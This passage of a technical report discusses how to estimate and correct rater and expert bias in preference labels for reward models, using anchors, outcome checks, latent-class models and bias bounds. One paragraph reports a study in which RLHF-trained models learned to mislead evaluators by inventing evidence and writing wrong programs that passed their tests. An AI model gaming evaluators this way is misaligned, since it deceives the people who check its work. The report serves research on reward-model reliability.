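When experts err only where raters do, the raters look much better than they are. The margin of error is also the smallest of the three, because a mistake that both groups make adds nothing to the gap between their labels. An analyst would therefore trust the estimate most when the two groups' mistakes overlap most. With 2,000 anchors, the margin in that column falls to 1.7 points, which gives an interval from about 58% to 62% that excludes the true value.

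If experts choose the longer answer as often as raters do, h is 65% and the correction is zero. If the experts also make the same mistakes as the raters on the same pairs, the two groups never disagree, and the raters appear perfect.

A few outcome-checked labels can give a more accurate estimate than any number of biased expert labels. Root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, includes error from both bias and chance. With unlimited expert labels it is 10 points here, all from bias. With n outcome-checked labels on randomly drawn pairs it is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which is also 10 points when n is 25 and falls to 5 points when n is 100. The number of outcome-checked labels needed to match the experts rises from 25 when their bias is 10 points to 100 at 5 points and 625 at 2 points.

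### Is this a general limit on learning from people?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims to prove that it is. His "Human-Bounded Intelligence" theorem states that a system trained mainly on human signals keeps a minimum error above zero, however large the model or the dataset. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

1. Everything the system learns about the correct answers comes through human labels.
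2. With enough data, the system fits those labels as well as possible.
3. Every model that fits the labels best has a true error at least γ above the lowest achievable error, where γ is greater than zero.

In the proof, the system approaches a model that fits the labels best (the second assumption), and such a model has an excess error of at least γ (the third assumption). The conclusion is valid, but the third assumption already contains it. An analyst cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular group of raters or experts causes such an excess error.

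Random annotation noise does not always create a gap. Rodriguez Dominguez also makes a stronger claim that implies it does, namely that a gap appears whenever human labels do not fully reveal the correct answer, for reasons that include such noise. But suppose raters are wrong in a random quarter of pairs, whichever answer is better. A model that learns from enough of their labels will give the better answer a 75% chance of winning in every pair, so it will always pick the better answer and there will be no gap.

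Another of his theorems states that in RLHF, if the raters' bias differs at all between policies, training against biased rewards must produce a worse policy than training against true ones. A counterexample is three answers with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and a bias that adds 1 to the second. The biased rewards are 3, 2 and 0, so the first answer is still the best even though the bias varies. The theorem also fails if raters only exaggerate real differences in quality, because the order of the answers does not change.

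The experiment on human preference data gives the theory little support. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 comparisons, using either human labels alone or human labels mixed with a second score from a language model, and tested them on 300 comparisons. Random guessing would score 50%. The models trained on human labels alone scored 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1%, and the best mixtures scored 44.0% to 46.5%. Reversing every choice would have raised all six scores above 50%, which suggests a fault in the training or the test. When he flipped 40% of the human labels, the lowest score fell only from 39.9% to 38.9%, although the labels then contained far less information.

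He also varied the number of training comparisons. Accuracy with human labels alone was higher at 16,000 comparisons than at 2,000 for all three models, so the results do not show a floor. At 8,000 comparisons, human labels alone beat the mixture for every model, although he states that the mixture matched or exceeded them at every size. The experiment could not have measured a gap between human judgment and the truth anyway, because the test labels were also human preferences.

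His test on school mathematics did have correct answers. A reward model trained on human preferences picked the correct solution in 69.6% of pairs. Mixing in enough of a correctness signal raised this to 100%, as expected, because that signal was the answer key. In a similar test on programming, a mixture that included program test results scored 48.1%, the same as the human-trained model alone. He attributes this to how he rescaled the scores before combining them. Outcome checks therefore help only if the training formula uses them properly.

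### When do experts share the raters' bias?

Comparing experts with crowdworkers reveals only the difference between their biases. To measure the bias they share, a researcher needs pairs of answers in which the better one is already known.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words), the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where necessary. They then converted judgments from 377 crowdworkers and 20 experts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The table converts the differences back into expected win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

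| Long answer compared with a short, correct one | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer is correct | 67% | 68% |
| Long answer has one minor factual error | 65% | 65% |
| Long answer has several major factual errors | 58% | 31% |

The experts noticed major errors that the crowdworkers overlooked, but preferred the long answer with a minor error as often as the crowdworkers did. An anchor set labelled by these experts would therefore correct the crowdworkers' tolerance of major errors but barely reduce their preference for length.

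Some of that preference may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more helpful despite a small mistake. But Wu and Aji also asked the annotators to judge accuracy alone, on which an answer with a factual error should never beat one without. The experts' expected preference for the long answer with a minor error fell from 65% to 57%, when it should have been below 50%.

The experts in this study had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the questions' topics. They spent about two minutes on each comparison and judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are imprecise. But subject knowledge does not necessarily remove the preference for length. The practising lawyers described at the start of the report also chose the higher-standard document much less often when it was shorter.

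The evidence on confident tone is more encouraging. Hosking and colleagues compared how often crowdworkers marked a factual error in an answer with how often the researchers did, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did when answers were cautious, but less than a tenth as many when answers were assertive. The researchers evidently did not share most of this bias toward overlooking errors in assertive answers. But they had designed the experiment and expected assertiveness to matter, and nobody checked their labels against an independent source, so the size of the crowdworkers' bias is uncertain.

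In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic writing. Expert anchors could correct this generosity if the developer wants the experts' standard.

The direction of the crowd's bias also varies. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) examined 50 written justifications from experts and 50 from crowdworkers. Experts cited completeness as decisive twice as often as crowdworkers did, while crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and preferred shorter answers. An analyst who treats the experts as correct would conclude that crowdworkers undervalue longer answers, but if the experts overvalue completeness, some of that apparent bias is the experts' own.

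Persuasive wrong answers can mislead even skilled, motivated people. Wen and colleagues recruited people with relevant experience, including teachers, editors and computing students, and paid them more for correct judgments. These evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after the language model was trained with RLHF. For question answering, the task-specific reward came from a model trained to imitate people who had judged answers without a time limit, so careful labels did not stop the language model from learning to mislead. The experiment doesn't show that the careful judges were fooled, because the reward model may have imitated them poorly.

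The evaluators' feedback suggests what an expert would have to do differently. After RLHF, the question-answering model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34. An expert who writes the same few tests will make the same mistakes, which running the full set would avoid.

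*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that human annotators reward sycophancy, meaning answers that match the user's beliefs, but it does not compare experts with crowdworkers. Knowing a lot about AI may not reduce bias much. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments labeled as written by a person, an AI system or both. The labels influenced their judgments even though they reported high AI expertise and frequent AI use.

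### When the reference is a panel of models or a crowd

Developers sometimes replace the experts with other AI judges, and the same algebra applies. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own writing. Llama 3.1 8B chose between its own summaries of news articles and summaries by GPT-3.5. The researchers treated the majority vote of three reference judges, all models from other families, as correct. If Llama chose its own summary and the reference judges preferred the other, the researchers classed Llama's choice as biased.

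They then had people check 283 of the reference judges' decisions.

| Llama chose | Reference judges chose | People agreed with the reference judges |
|---|---|---|
| Its own summary | Llama's summary | 84.7% |
| The other summary | The other summary | 90.5% |
| Its own summary | The other summary ("biased") | 43.8% |
| All checked items | | 80.2% |

People sided with Llama in more than half of the choices classed as biased. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers selected the items. If the reference judges are right 80% of the time and Llama 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, then the reference judges are right in 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% of the cases where the two disagree, even though they are no worse at judging these items than any others. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. The published rates imply that the biased class contained between 31 and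 62 items, so the 43.8% has a margin of error of 12 to 17 points.

Barzdukas and colleagues' main result is that adjusting Llama's internal activations reversed up to 97% of the choices classed as biased. If the checked items are typical, more than half of those reversals moved Llama away from the summary that people preferred.

An analyst with an anchor set can run into the same problem, because residual correction depends entirely on the anchors where raters and experts disagree. Experts could match a better standard on 80% of all items and still be unreliable on the disputed ones. Even high accuracy on disputed anchors would not rule out shared bias. When experts err only where raters also err, the experts are right in every dispute, and the 10 points of shared bias come from pairs that nobody disputes.

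Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use a crowd as the reference. They noticed that reward models give some language models' answers higher scores than those models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena would justify. Their correction has four steps:

1. Choose a language model that the reward model appears to overrate and another for comparison. They used a version of Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini.
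2. Calculate from the Arena ratings how often the overrated model should win.
3. Find a single number Δ which, added to every score of the overrated model, makes the reward model's average predicted win rate match that figure.
4. Use the adjusted scores to label comparisons between the two models' answers to 20,000 prompts, and train the reward model on these labels.

The correction improved most of the reward models tested. On RM-Bench, whose pairs have a known better answer and vary in style, the average score of the most mismatched reward model rose from 69.9 to 71.5. Training it on the same comparisons without the adjustment raised the score only to 70.0. The score of a reward model with little mismatch fell by 0.3. The benchmark's labels do not come from the Arena votes, so the gains are evidence that the correction removed more error than it added on these pairs.

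Nobody verified the Arena votes, and the correction moves the reward model towards the voters' answer, just as expert anchors move an estimate to the experts' answer. If voters overrate long or confident answers, a reward model that matches their ratings perfectly will overrate them too.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often certain features appeared in chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The ratio fell from 2.38 to 0.61 for emoji and from 1.24 to 0.87 for bold text, but hardly moved for length, from 1.05 to 1.06. The length ratio was close to 1 from the start, so there was little to correct, and the result does not prove that voters and reward models share a length bias. The fall for emoji could be an overcorrection, because a single Δ lowers the scores of all the overrated model's answers, good and bad, and the votes don't establish whether emoji deserve a penalty. Fitting a separate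 Δ for each of six types of prompt raised the RM-Bench average from 71.4 to 72.3.

### Correcting the experts with outcome checks

An analyst who can check some outcomes can measure the experts' bias in the same way as the raters'. This adds a third level to residual correction:

estimate = average rater label in the pool
+ average of (expert label − rater label) on the expert anchors
+ average of (outcome − expert label) on the checked comparisons

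The expected values of the three terms are p, h − p and θ − h, so the experts' rate cancels and the sum is θ. In the running example, this gives 65 − 5 − 10 = 50%. The calculation needs no model of either group's mistakes, and it works even if both groups make the same ones.

The experts' labels still reduce the number of outcome checks needed, because they are closer to the outcomes than the raters' labels. With a very large number of expert labels, reaching a 5-point margin of error takes about 215 outcome checks. Correcting the raters' labels directly with outcome checks takes 350, and using outcome checks alone takes 384.

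The analyst can also estimate the experts' s₁ and s₀ from the checked comparisons and solve the earlier equation for θ, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* does:

θ = (h − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀) = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 0.50

This applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to the experts, with the strengths and weaknesses described earlier. For example, if the analyst measures s₀ as 20% instead of 25%, the estimate becomes 53%.

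Both methods assume that experts make the same kinds of mistakes on checkable comparisons as on the rest, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section. If the experts' bias were 4 points on short programs with tests and 10 points in the whole pool, the three-level estimate would be 56%. That is better than 60%, but the analyst would have no sign that 6 points of bias remained.

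### Hiding the feature that causes the bias

Where no outcome check exists, the analyst can try to keep the bias out of the experts' labels. If experts cannot see which opinion the user expressed, they cannot favour an answer because it agrees with that opinion. Rewriting both answers in a neutral tone can remove differences in how confident they sound.

The image labels that Penquitt and colleagues collected without suggestions are an example. The researchers also used these labels to test a correction, which moved the other labels closer to them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers' labels on a subjective task moved towards an AI model's suggestions. The paper leaves open whether specialists would resist the suggestions better, but this doesn't matter if the analyst hides such suggestions from the experts.

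Length is harder to hide. Someone else can break both answers into separate claims, which the experts check without seeing the full answers. Length can then affect the label only through the number of correct and incorrect claims, but the label no longer reflects how clear or well organised the answers are. Cutting both answers to the same length could remove useful content. Training methods that suppress length have a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two such methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to care about length and favoured the longer answer.

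The analyst can measure how a feature affects the experts' choices by hiding it in a random half of the anchors. If experts choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs when they see the full answers and 52% when they see only the claims, the presentation accounts for 8 points. Those 8 points are bias only if the presentation doesn't make an answer better. The method also detects only the features that someone thought to hide.

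Asking narrower questions is a cheaper but partial remedy. In Wu and Aji's study, asking about accuracy alone reduced the experts' preference for the long answer with an error but did not remove it. The same experts also tended to favour the second answer they were shown. An analyst can cancel that bias without knowing its strength by showing each pair in both orders.

A project can also use experts whose mistakes have different causes. One programmer could read the code while another only runs it and inspects the output. A confident comment in the code might mislead the first but could not affect the second. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who both read the code, and a persistent difference between them shows that at least one is biased.

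### Estimating both groups' errors without correct labels

If two groups make independent mistakes, an analyst can estimate the error rates of both without knowing any correct answers. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to do this for two medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). Their method is a latent-class model, which treats the correct answer as a hidden category.

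For preference labels, the raters and the experts replace the two tests, and both label two sets of comparisons. Each pair in a set falls into one of four groups, depending on whether both choose the longer answer, only the raters do, only the experts do, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each set gives three independent numbers, and two sets give six. There are also six unknowns, which are the true preference rate in each set and two flip rates each for the raters and the experts.

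The equations have a usable solution under four conditions:

- The longer answer is better more often in one set than in the other.
- Each group has the same flip rates in both sets.
- Both groups are better than chance.
- Once the correct answer is given, a mistake by the raters makes a mistake by the experts neither more nor less likely.

The last condition can hold even when the experts are biased. Raters and experts may both favour longer answers, but the model fails when they misjudge the same pairs.

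Suppose the longer answer is better in 30% of one set and 70% of the other, and both groups have the flip rates used in this section. In half of the comparisons, experts err only where raters also err. In the other half, the two groups err independently. Solving the six equations gives these results:

| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better, first set | 30% | 40% |
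| Longer answer better, second set | 70% | 72% |
| Raters' flip rates (longer better, shorter better) | 10%, 40% | 7%, 30% |
| Experts' flip rates (longer better, shorter better) | 5%, 25% | 1%, 11% |

The estimates reproduce all the observed shares exactly, so no test of fit would detect the error. If the sets are the same size, the model estimates an average preference rate of 56%, compared with 60% from treating the experts as correct and a true value of 50%. The model removes some of the shared bias but overestimates both groups' accuracy, as the Dawid-Skene method does when raters share mistakes.

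Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that skilled people's mistakes can be far from independent. When people judged programs, their ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent given the correct answer, two people's ratings would have correlated at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). These evaluators were students with similar training who used similar tests, so a specialist might share fewer of their mistakes.

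*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the independence condition. It combines several imperfect labels and allows their mistakes to share causes, provided the analyst has recorded those causes and included them in the model. For example, if heavily padded answers mislead both experts and raters, their mistakes might be independent among pairs with the same amount of padding. The method would still fail if some unrecorded feature, such as a plausible invented source, also misled both groups. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) also uses several human labels that may be wrong, but it mainly addresses random mistakes, which are less likely to coincide.

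### Assuming a limit on the experts' bias

An analyst who cannot measure the experts' bias can state how large it might be and report a range. If the experts' average bias is at most B in either direction, then

h − B ≤ θ ≤ h + B

With h = 60% and B = 10 points, the true preference rate lies between 50% and 70%. If the analyst also assumes that experts do not favour shorter answers, the range narrows to 50–60%. Sampling error, with the 4.4-point margin from the earlier table, widens it to about 46–64%.

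The analyst can also apply the limit to the experts' error rates. Suppose the experts wrongly reject the longer answer at most 10% of the time and wrongly choose it at most 30% of the time. θ is lowest if they never wrongly reject it and wrongly choose it 30% of the time, which gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 43%. θ is highest if they wrongly reject it 10% of the time and never wrongly choose it, which gives 0.60 / 0.90 = 67%. This range includes the raters' 65%, so under these assumptions the analyst could not conclude that the raters favour longer answers too much.

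B sets the width of the range, and the raters' and experts' labels cannot show whether it is large enough. Analysts can estimate a plausible value from studies with known answers or, more directly, from outcome checks on similar comparisons. They can also calculate how much expert bias it would take to change the decision. If a new system wins 60% of its comparisons after correction, with a margin of error of 4 points, they can still conclude that it is better as long as the experts' bias in its favour is smaller than 6 points. If it wins only 53% with the same margin, the result is inconclusive even if the experts are unbiased.
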